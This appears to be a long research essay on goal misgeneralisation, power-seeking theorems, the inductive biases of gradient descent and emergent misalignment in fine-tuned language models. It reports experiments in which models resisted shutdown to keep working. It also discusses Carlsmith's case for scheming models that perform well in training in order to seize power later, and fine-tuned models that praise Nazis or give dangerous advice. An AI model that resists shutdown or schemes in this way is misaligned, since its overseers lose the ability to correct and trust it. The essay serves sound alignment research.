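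An example with three states shows the problem. A robot spends its training in a hall. It could step out into the stairwell at any time, but it never does, and the door would lock behind it. In the stairwell it could stay or switch itself off. Suppose its goal gives 1 for each step in the hall, 0 for each step in the stairwell and 5 for switching off, with a discount of 0.9. Staying in the hall is worth 10, while stepping out and then switching off is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The goal therefore fits the robot's behavior in training. But if someone carries the robot into the stairwell, it switches itself off, because that is worth 5 and staying there is worth 0.

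Swapping the rewards of the two unvisited states gives the stairwell 5 and being off 0. Stepping out into the stairwell and staying there is then worth 50. A robot with this goal would have left the hall during training, so the goal is not in the set.

This invalidates the theorem's conclusion as well as its proof. The stairwell is both the new state and the only recurrent state within reach, so n is 1. By the theorem, at least half of the orbit's goals that fit training should then favour staying on. The table shows all six arrangements.

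| Hall | Stairwell | Off | Fits training? | Choice in the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Switches off |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Switches off |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Stays on |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | No | Stays on |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | No | Stays on |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | No | Stays on |

Only one of the three goals that fit training favours staying on.

The simple repair is to require that the agent could not have reached, from any training state, the recurrent states that the proof uses in its swaps. The proof still holds if the robot could have used an off switch in training, because the swap lowers the reward for being off, which makes an option the robot already declined even less attractive.

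With this condition, the theorem still covers the cases Krakovna and Kramar had in mind. No action in a CoinRun training level leads to a level with the coin somewhere else, and no action in a test flat leads to a customer's kitchen. But it no longer covers an agent that gets into a new situation by opening a door it had always left shut.

### Probable and predictive

The title of Krakovna and Kramar's paper refers to a test for definitions of an AI system's "objective". Rohin Shah, whose team ran the invisible-coin experiment, proposed the test in 2023. A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is *predictive* if knowing that a system has such an objective, and how it behaved in training, lets someone foresee important parts of its behaviour in new situations.

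Shah could not find a definition of "objective" that was both likely to apply to trained systems and useful for predicting their behaviour outside training. If an objective is any function that the agent's training behaviour maximises, trained systems very probably have one, but many such functions differ on everything outside training. If it is a simple function that the agent maximises in every situation, it would be highly predictive, but he saw no strong argument that deep learning produces systems with such objectives. He concluded that arguments about the objectives of future systems make the danger plausible but don't justify confidence in it.

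Krakovna and Kramar answer that the set can be predictive about shutdown even if it predicts little else. Turner objected to this too in an online exchange with Krakovna, although the proof builds on his theorem. He told her that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent studying power-seeking and sometimes fantasised about retracting his papers on it.

His main evidence was the maze network trained to find cheese in the top-right region. A goal in the set could match the training reward in every training maze but reward only the bottom-left square in new mazes, and most goals in the set are about as arbitrary. Suppose a new maze has 100 squares where the mouse could settle, and distances hardly matter. If every arrangement of rewards is equally likely, there is a 2% chance that the mouse's favourite square is either the cheese square or the top-right corner. The chance of this happening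 in ten new mazes in a row is about 1 in 100 million billion. Yet the real network usually went to the cheese, and sometimes to the top-right corner.

Turner had expected something like this before he saw the results. He hypothesised that networks learn to pursue things that obviously accompanied their past rewards, so he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there. The observed behaviour would be almost impossible by comparison if the goal were drawn at random, which is strong evidence that training doesn't work that way.

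Krakovna agreed that the set does not predict how a network generalises, but argued that one can foresee power-seeking without foreseeing the rest. If the same maze has an off switch in addition to its 100 squares, a random draw gives no idea where the mouse will go, but the mouse stays on under at least 100/101 of the arrangements, or 99%. Turner accepted this and said he had mixed up Shah's two terms. He agreed that the theorem is predictive about power-seeking given its assumptions, but denied that the assumptions are probable. He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons.

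Both of them are right about their own half of the test, so the theorem shows less than its title suggests. It is fairly likely that a well-trained agent behaves as if it had some goal in the set, but the set includes goals that favour shutdown. Assuming that the goal is drawn at random from the set makes it possible to predict the agent's behaviour, but the maze results count against that assumption.

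Krakovna suspected that the conclusion would survive without it. She regarded the motives in Turner's hypothesis as a kind of training-compatible goal, and expected that staying on would help with most of them. This is plausible for a mouse that has not yet reached its cheese, but less so for an agent that has practised shutting down. Suppose the manufacturer ends every session in the test flats by ordering the robot to switch itself off, and rewards it for obeying. If being off in a customer's home counts as a new state, the theorem lets the goal assign it any reward, even after the robot has obeyed thousands of these orders. If being off is the same state everywhere, the robot has already visited it, and the theorem does not apply. But if a network still seeks cheese in new mazes, a robot trained to obey shutdown orders may well keep obeying them in new homes.

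### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind support the conclusion that people usually want from them, which is that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
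- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So we need to know what else an agent wants to get from the first claim to the second, and how much it wants it to get to the third. Thorstad thinks Krakovna and Kramar's result supports the second claim, and only for avoiding shutdown.

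That is a fair description of what they proved, and they did not claim more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a partial defence of the idea that power is useful for most goals, replies to the wider criticism. It argues that such results are more likely to predict what agents do if those agents will be able to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. There is good reason to expect this, because an agent with absolute power could bring about whatever outcome it ranks highest, whereas a bank robber gains some money and still lives among other people. We therefore need to know less about the agent's goals to expect that absolute power will tempt it. But an agent that ranks human control highly could still decline, and the paper leaves open how hard it will be to build such agents.

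Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of the true moral values of these acts, helping would not be the best act, but this gives no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. In the same way, he argues, the number of ways to disempower humanity gives no reason to expect that an agent with some moral understanding and motivation will choose one. A separate objection, which he calls designer neutrality, is that the theorems assume very little about the people who build these systems. They therefore show what might happen if designers used no judgement, not what is likely given the choices designers will make.

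Krakovna and Kramar can answer the charge of designer neutrality better than Turner could in his earlier work, because their set of goals depends on the designers' decisions. The manufacturer chooses the reward function and the test flats, and the set excludes any goal that would have led to different behaviour in those flats. Their theorem is neutral only about situations that training did not cover. But a designer can also influence behaviour in those situations if the network generalises predictably, so the reply holds only to the extent that the random-draw assumption does.

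Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. Suppose the laundry robot can choose between nine rooms and a Dreamland with 91 states. If every arrangement of rewards is equally likely and the robot cares enough about the future, its favourite state is in Dreamland 91% of the time. The argument that robots tend to avoid the off switch then also implies that this robot will usually enter Dreamland, where it can do no harm.

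Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner's model. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, designers can easily neutralise dangerous ones. If they would not, because 91 ways of counting sheep are no more attractive than one, then predicting their behaviour requires knowing how they value states, not just how many states there are. The second option is more sensible, because a robot trained on clothes and baskets has had reason to distinguish a bedroom from a bathroom but not one dream from another. A defender of the model could therefore count only the differences that affect how the network has learned to value states. But n would then depend on the network's internals, and nobody could determine it from a map of the environment alone.

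In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds that goals should misgeneralise less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Thorstad's 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions.

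### What shutdown tests measure

Experiments on language models offer evidence about whether trained agents avoid shutdown, but may not settle the question. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the one he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They asked thirteen models to solve maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of trials.

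When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2%. A team at DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the effect. He also points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had continued, so the experiment does not show how they would respond if their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

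The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which is about goals that an agent acquires in training. The models were trying to finish a task from the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents at work into shutdown tests, acknowledges the same limit and warns that agents with misaligned goals from training may resist more. Its tests also measure only whether an agent complies once a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The paper suggests running such tests on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and giving agents the chance to influence whether a shutdown request is sent.

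## What steers gradient descent among the goals that fit

If gradient descent picked a goal at random from all those that fit the data, the maze network would almost never have gone to the cheese. Gradient descent is evidently more likely to produce some of these goals than others. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and it narrows the outcome further than the data alone can.

The bias has at least three sources. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Gradient descent moves in small steps from the initial weights, which makes some solutions easier to reach than others. When training has several stages, each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which have no goals, so it applies to agents only indirectly.

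### Why simple behaviour is common

A single artificial neuron shows how weight settings can favour simple behaviour. Suppose the laundry robot decides whether to pick up a garment from two facts: d is 1 if the garment is dirty and 0 if not, and f is 1 if it lies on the floor and 0 if not. The robot picks the garment up when

w₁d + w₂f + b > 0

and each of the weights w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 27 settings. Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 possible rules, but these rules share the settings very unevenly. Twelve settings produce "never pick anything up" and four produce "pick everything up". Another eleven rules have one setting each, and three have none.

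In the test flats, every garment is dirty and on the floor, and the robot should pick it up. Eight of the 16 rules do this. Ten weight settings fit the data, and four of them produce the rule "pick everything up", so a random choice among settings gives that rule a probability of 4 in 10, compared with 1 in 8 if all eight rules were equally likely. The rule the designers want, "pick up whatever is dirty", has a probability of only 1 in 10. A bias towards simple rules can therefore make an unintended rule more likely than the intended one.

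### Gradient descent against a random draw

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training follows these proportions in large networks. A function, in this context, is a complete rule from inputs to outputs. For each function f that fits a training set S, they compared two probabilities. One is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method that works through the data in small random batches, ends at f. The other is the probability of getting f by choosing weights at random and keeping only networks that make no training errors:

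P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the share of all weight settings that produce f, and P(S) is the share that fit the data. For the neuron, when f is "pick everything up", P(f)/P(S) is 4/27 divided by 10/27, or 0.4.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping each run when the network made no training errors. They recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers as one function. Choosing weights at random until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

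SGD and random sampling had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples, and a few dozen of them made up 90% of each. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong and random sampling 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network and other data, including film reviews. They concluded that most of the bias exists before training starts, in how weights translate into functions, and that SGD adds only secondary effects.

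However, the 100 test images came from the same collection as the training images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they would disagree about every picture of another kind. Similarly, the goals "coin" and "end of the level" lead an agent to behave differently only in levels unlike those it trained on.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of random sampling. The paper describes earlier tests whose results conflicted. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew weights at random until a network fitted up to 32 training images, and these networks did worse than SGD's. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a technique from molecular physics, and found that in many models a typical random solution did about as well as SGD or better.

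Pakman's team suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They trained networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images. To estimate how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy, they ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty for returning to levels it has often visited. Once the walk visits all levels equally often, the size of each level's penalty shows how common that level is.

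When Pakman and colleagues used 30 training images of digits, a typical random solution in their basic network classified 28.5% of test images correctly, and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank from 30 percentage points to under 14, and it generally shrank for the other networks and for pictures of clothing too. The researchers infer that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's structure matters more as data accumulate.

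This depends partly on the measure. On the digits, the random solution made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The researchers also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from those engineers normally use. Still, gradient descent did better than a random draw in all 18 combinations of network, data and training-set size, so its way of searching must contribute something.

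Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defend a weaker version of the idea. They think it unlikely that training samples weights exactly as a random draw would, because SGD does not visit the weights within a region of good solutions in the same proportions. They suggest instead that the chance of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's size. In their measurements, networks that memorised their training data and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. Even the large regions are tiny. Scherlis and Belrose put the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, from its distribution of starting weights at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

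### A short walk from the starting weights

Suppose a robot's attraction to a container is w₁ if the container is white plus w₂ if it is basket-shaped, and training pushes the total towards 1. In the test flats the only container is a white basket, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits. Whenever the total is wrong, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because both features are present. It therefore ends at the fitting pair nearest to where it started. From (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.8, 0), perhaps because the robot had previously learned to fetch white towels, it ends at (0.9, 0.1).

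Gradient descent from (0, 0) never produces a negative weight, but a random draw often would. Drawing both weights from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeping only pairs that add up to 1, would leave a negative weight in about 48% of the pairs. A robot with a negative weight would be repelled by white things or by baskets.

How strongly a feature shows up in the network also matters. If whiteness registers as 2 instead of 1, perhaps because it covers many pixels, its weight gets twice the gradient and each unit of weight has twice the effect. Gradient descent from (0, 0) then ends with w₁ at 0.4 and w₂ at 0.2. Whiteness supplies 0.8 of the attraction and shape 0.2, so in the customer's home a white bathtub attracts the robot four times as strongly as a blue basket.

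Large networks lack this simple geometry, but the path training takes still affects which solution it reaches. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with reasonable settings, SGD comes to resemble a random draw from the good solutions, adjusted for which ones the weights can reach from their current position. Mingard's team also tried an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. It missed functions that accounted for about a third of SGD's results, and they suggest the tiny steps may be the reason.

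### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the starting point directly in agents. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on a different target, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. In a second stage, the researchers trained a copy of each agent on each of eight red or black targets, which added 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

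They tested all 108 agents in 276 kinds of maze, one for every pair of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. Training had never required a choice between two targets, yet the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, using three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This figure includes further agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.)

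Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared little about diamonds. Black mattered least, probably because the maze walls were black. In Langosco's maze, the agent had followed colour and chosen a yellow gem over a red line. An agent's preference therefore depends on the particular shapes and colours involved.

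Earlier targets continued to influence the agents. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. When two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. This is probably because seeking red already led it to the target, so training had little error left to correct.

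Brown and Young built a small model of this process. It describes each agent by ten numbers, w, and gives an object with features φ the value φ·Sw, where S is a table that records how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. In a maze with a single object of value v, the predicted chance that the agent goes to it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). A stage of training on a target with features φ changes w to

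w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where 1/τ is the value that the target has once training is complete. This is the same movement as in the robot's two weights, to the nearest point that meets the new requirement. S and τ are the same for all agents.

The table applies the published values of S and τ to four training histories. For simplicity, every feature starts at 0. Using the fitted starting point, which was somewhat lower, would change the numbers but not the pattern.

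| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The value of the cross falls from 0.97 to 0.36 if the agent trains on the red diamond first. The last two agents had the same training in opposite orders, but one values crosses more than twice as much as the other. Adding up the fitted values for each object implies that both agents should slightly prefer their first target to their most recent one, though the researchers don't report measuring this preference.

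For a broader test, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with a worthless second object in some stages. They fitted the model to all 298 agents, and its predictions of which object an agent would choose more often were correct for 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version given only the last stage of training was correct for 77.3%, and a version given all the targets but not their order was correct for 87.1%. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the three figures to 79.0%, 71.7% and 78.6%.

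An agent's whole training history therefore predicts its goal considerably better than its latest reward function does, but the order of training adds little on average. Order helped more when the researchers fitted the model to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones. Leaving order out then raised the prediction error by 9%. The model also predicted well for training histories left out of the fitting. The study used one kind of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, and no agent had more than two stages. It also assumes that the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes better than goals such as "dirty clothes into the basket".

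### The counting argument

The goals in these experiments all have some visible connection to the task, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a type of model that could have almost any goal. This model, a schemer, performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Whatever its long-term goal is, a high score now may help it achieve that goal, whereas a model without such a plan needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.

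There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, so under the strict version of the argument, we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a model somewhat better than humans that has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

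In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object to the form of the argument because the same reasoning implies that neural networks should never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can give any output on other inputs, so there are "more" networks that memorise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that answer those 992 correctly has over 430 million digits, and almost all of them fail on other problems, yet real networks still learn to add.

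Networks that memorise their training data exist, so training must somehow avoid them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but hardly better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of normally trained networks, one of which got 98.5% of new cases right.

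The comparison shows that a more numerous kind of function is not necessarily more likely to be learned, but it is weaker evidence about goals. An addition network passes the test if it solves new problems of the same kind. The CoinRun agents passed a similar test, since they could handle new levels as long as the coin stayed in its usual place. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that training performance predicts performance on fairly different data, but a high average score on such data does not rule out a goal that leads to failure only in rare situations.

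Evan Hubinger replied that the comparison should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. A function is what a network does, and many different programs or weight settings can produce the same one. For example, adding comments to the shortest program that draws a straight line produces any number of longer programs that draw the same line. If one counts programs, simple functions get a large share, and the prediction that networks always memorise disappears. Hubinger said that his own arguments for deceptive models had always been about parameterisations. For the neuron, the probability of "pick everything up" rose from 1 in 8 when counting rules to 4 in 10 when counting weights.

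The reply preserves counting as a method, but the conclusion no longer follows just because schemers can have many goals. One must estimate how much of the space of weights those goals occupy. One of the essay's two authors answered that reasoning about abstract programs has no clear bearing on neural networks, but took arguments about a network's parameters somewhat more seriously.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all, because they think it assumes that a network has a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Such an engine would have to keep information useful for every possible goal, which is inefficient, so they expect training to produce specialised habits instead. In their view, a goal is just a way of describing behaviour. Their objection is a good reason not to treat goals as equally likely contents of a slot. But one can count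 weight settings without assuming a slot, by asking which goal best describes the behaviour each setting produces.

### How many bits apart

A function with a longer description gets less weight because fewer programs compute it. Among all programs that are 100 bits long, a function that needs 20 particular bits at the start and leaves the other 80 free accounts for one program in 2²⁰. A function that needs 21 accounts for half as many. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise states that of two theories that explain the data equally well, the shorter is exponentially more likely.

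Suppose 1,000 unintended goals compete with one intended goal, and each extra bit of length halves a goal's weight. If all the goals are equally long, the intended goal has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If each unintended goal is 10 bits longer than the intended one, together they weigh 1,000/1,024, or 0.98 times as much as the intended goal, so the odds are about even. If each is 12 bits longer, they weigh 1,000/4,096, or 0.24 times as much, and the intended goal has a probability of 80%. If this last case also includes one unintended goal that is 3 bits shorter than the intended one, that goal alone weighs 8 times as much as the intended goal, whose probability drops to 11%.

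The number of goals matters less than their length. Doubling the number of competitors has the same effect as shortening each of them by one bit. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, since there are more long descriptions than short ones. If the number of goals that fit doubled with each extra bit, the goals at each length would have the same total weight.

The dispute is then about which goal is simpler for the network. One argument for schemers is that they can have very simple goals, because any goal will motivate them to do well in training. But a schemer also needs to plan far ahead and work out each time that doing the task serves its plan. Suppose this machinery adds 12 bits. If the thousand goals are each as long as the intended one, schemers together have 0.24 times the intended goal's weight. If each goal is 5 bits shorter, each schemer is only 7 bits longer overall, and together they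 have nearly 8 times its weight. A 5-bit difference is therefore enough to reverse the result, and nobody can measure these quantities that precisely.

One also cannot tell which goal gradient descent will favour by checking which is shorter to state in English. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense. The claim that networks tend to learn simple goals therefore means little until one specifies the measure. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that if "simple" means only "has a short code in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", calling a goal simple is just another way of calling it likely.

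Some evidence about the biases of neural networks counts against scheming, but not decisively. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must switch abruptly from obedience to rebellion when it notices subtle cues that it could escape. But a useful assistant must also react sharply to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction. Deep networks also behave rather like collections of shallower ones, which may be bad at long chains of reasoning, though a model that writes out its reasoning can carry a long chain across many steps.

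For a network that starts with random weights and sees only pixels, a large white object may be much easier to pick out than a laundry basket, even though the laundry robot's designers would probably call the basket a simpler target because they have a word for it. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses had a salience of 8.9 and black only 1.6, a difference nobody could have deduced from the words "cross" and "black". For a network already trained on text and pictures of laundry, the basket may be just as easy to pick out, so pretraining can change which goal is simpler before the network receives any reward.

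## What pretraining and prompts add in language models

Reinforcement learning comes late in training a language model. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which a character called the assistant answers helpfully. They also often place a system prompt, a standing instruction to this character, before each conversation. When reinforcement learning begins, the network already has concepts such as honesty and cheating, habits of style, and a description of the character whose lines it writes.

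This changes which goals training can easily produce. Training had to build the maze network's cheese detectors from random weights. A language model can often switch from a kind character to a cruel one after a single sentence in its prompt, so a small change to its weights may be enough to make the switch permanent. Gradient descent tends to find solutions close to where it starts, and for a language model these include many of the characters and motives that people have written about.

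### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often build this closeness into the training objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the common form:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is an answer, r(x) its reward, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. The policy with the highest J is

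π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

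Suppose the starting model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the grader gives the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. If β is 1, the factor for the rewarded answer is e, or about 2.72. Its weight rises to 0.272 while the other answer's weight stays at 0.9, so its probability rises to only 0.23. If β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.9996.

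With β at 1, a model that always gave the rewarded answer would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −1.30. The optimum scores 0.16, and the unchanged starting model scores 0.10. Even a perfect search for the best policy would produce a model that gets less than a quarter of the available reward.

One could restore the match by counting the penalty as part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the objective equals the expected value of

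r′(x) = r(x) + β log π₀(x) − β log π(x)

But this reward changes as the model changes, and it falls for any given answer as the model gives that answer more often. Although it correctly describes the training objective, it would be an odd goal for a model to pursue.

A low β brings the score close to the maximum without removing the influence of the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 90% of the time, correctly in plain words 8% of the time, and correctly with some flattery 2% of the time. The grader gives 1 for any correct answer. With β at 0.1, almost all answers become correct, but plain ones remain four times as common as flattering ones, because answers that earn the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other. But with the same β, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches only about 2% at the optimum, even if it alone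 earns the reward of 1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, the penalty keeps the model's writing varied. Without it, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, however well the reward function captured what people want. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about how developers adapt language models.

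That conclusion applies to the ideal endpoint, and real training may stop well before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The formula also covers only answers to the prompts used in training. It doesn't determine how a network with shared weights will answer other prompts, where different learned goals can produce different answers.

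### Broad lessons from narrow data

Much of the evidence on how language models generalise comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply answers and training makes the model more likely to produce them. The update has the same form as a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for every answer, except that the model did not generate the answers.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that such training can have surprisingly broad effects. They fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that it didn't mention. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code when asked for code, but otherwise behaved normally, would have fitted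 the training data just as well.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and Neel Nanda (2025) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, and found it difficult. (Edward Turner is not Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.) In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not limit the misalignment to medicine. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model was still broadly misaligned. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

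The team trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalising KL divergence from the original chat model on subjects other than medicine. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Across three ways of fine-tuning, general models fitted the medical examples better than narrow ones did, with a smaller change to the weights, and adding noise to that change harmed them less. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

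The better fit is partly a result of the setup, because only the narrow models had to meet a second requirement. Their relapse is stronger evidence, because it shows that further training on medical examples leads a model away from the narrow solution even when it starts there.

It is still puzzling that a model with a general fault does better on medical questions. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model needs a gate that recognises medical questions, and that the usual training loss heavily penalises the gate's rare failures. The loss for each answer, treated here as a single choice for simplicity, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A general model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.22. A narrow model might give it 0.85 when the gate works and 0.001 when the gate fails.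 If the gate fails 3% of the time, the narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.82, but so is its average loss, at 0.36.

A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The team had not yet tested the explanation. Another reader pointed out that a language model had written the bad advice after receiving a short instruction to be subtly harmful. A brief description of a character is therefore enough to reproduce the data, while "harmful, but only about medicine" is slightly longer. In this reader's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary conditional rule.

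How far a model generalizes the broad lesson depends on the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied twelve combinations of model and dataset. They took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and recorded the activations each one produced before fine-tuning. The closer these were to the average activation for the training questions, the more harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the best result.

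The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested an earlier finding that fine-tuning on different datasets changes a model's activations in much the same direction. The directions were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

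Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the popular account that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with an evil character. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on distance in this way. The results do count against complete replacement, but a network could also learn a character that becomes active mainly in contexts resembling its training data, which would produce the same pattern.

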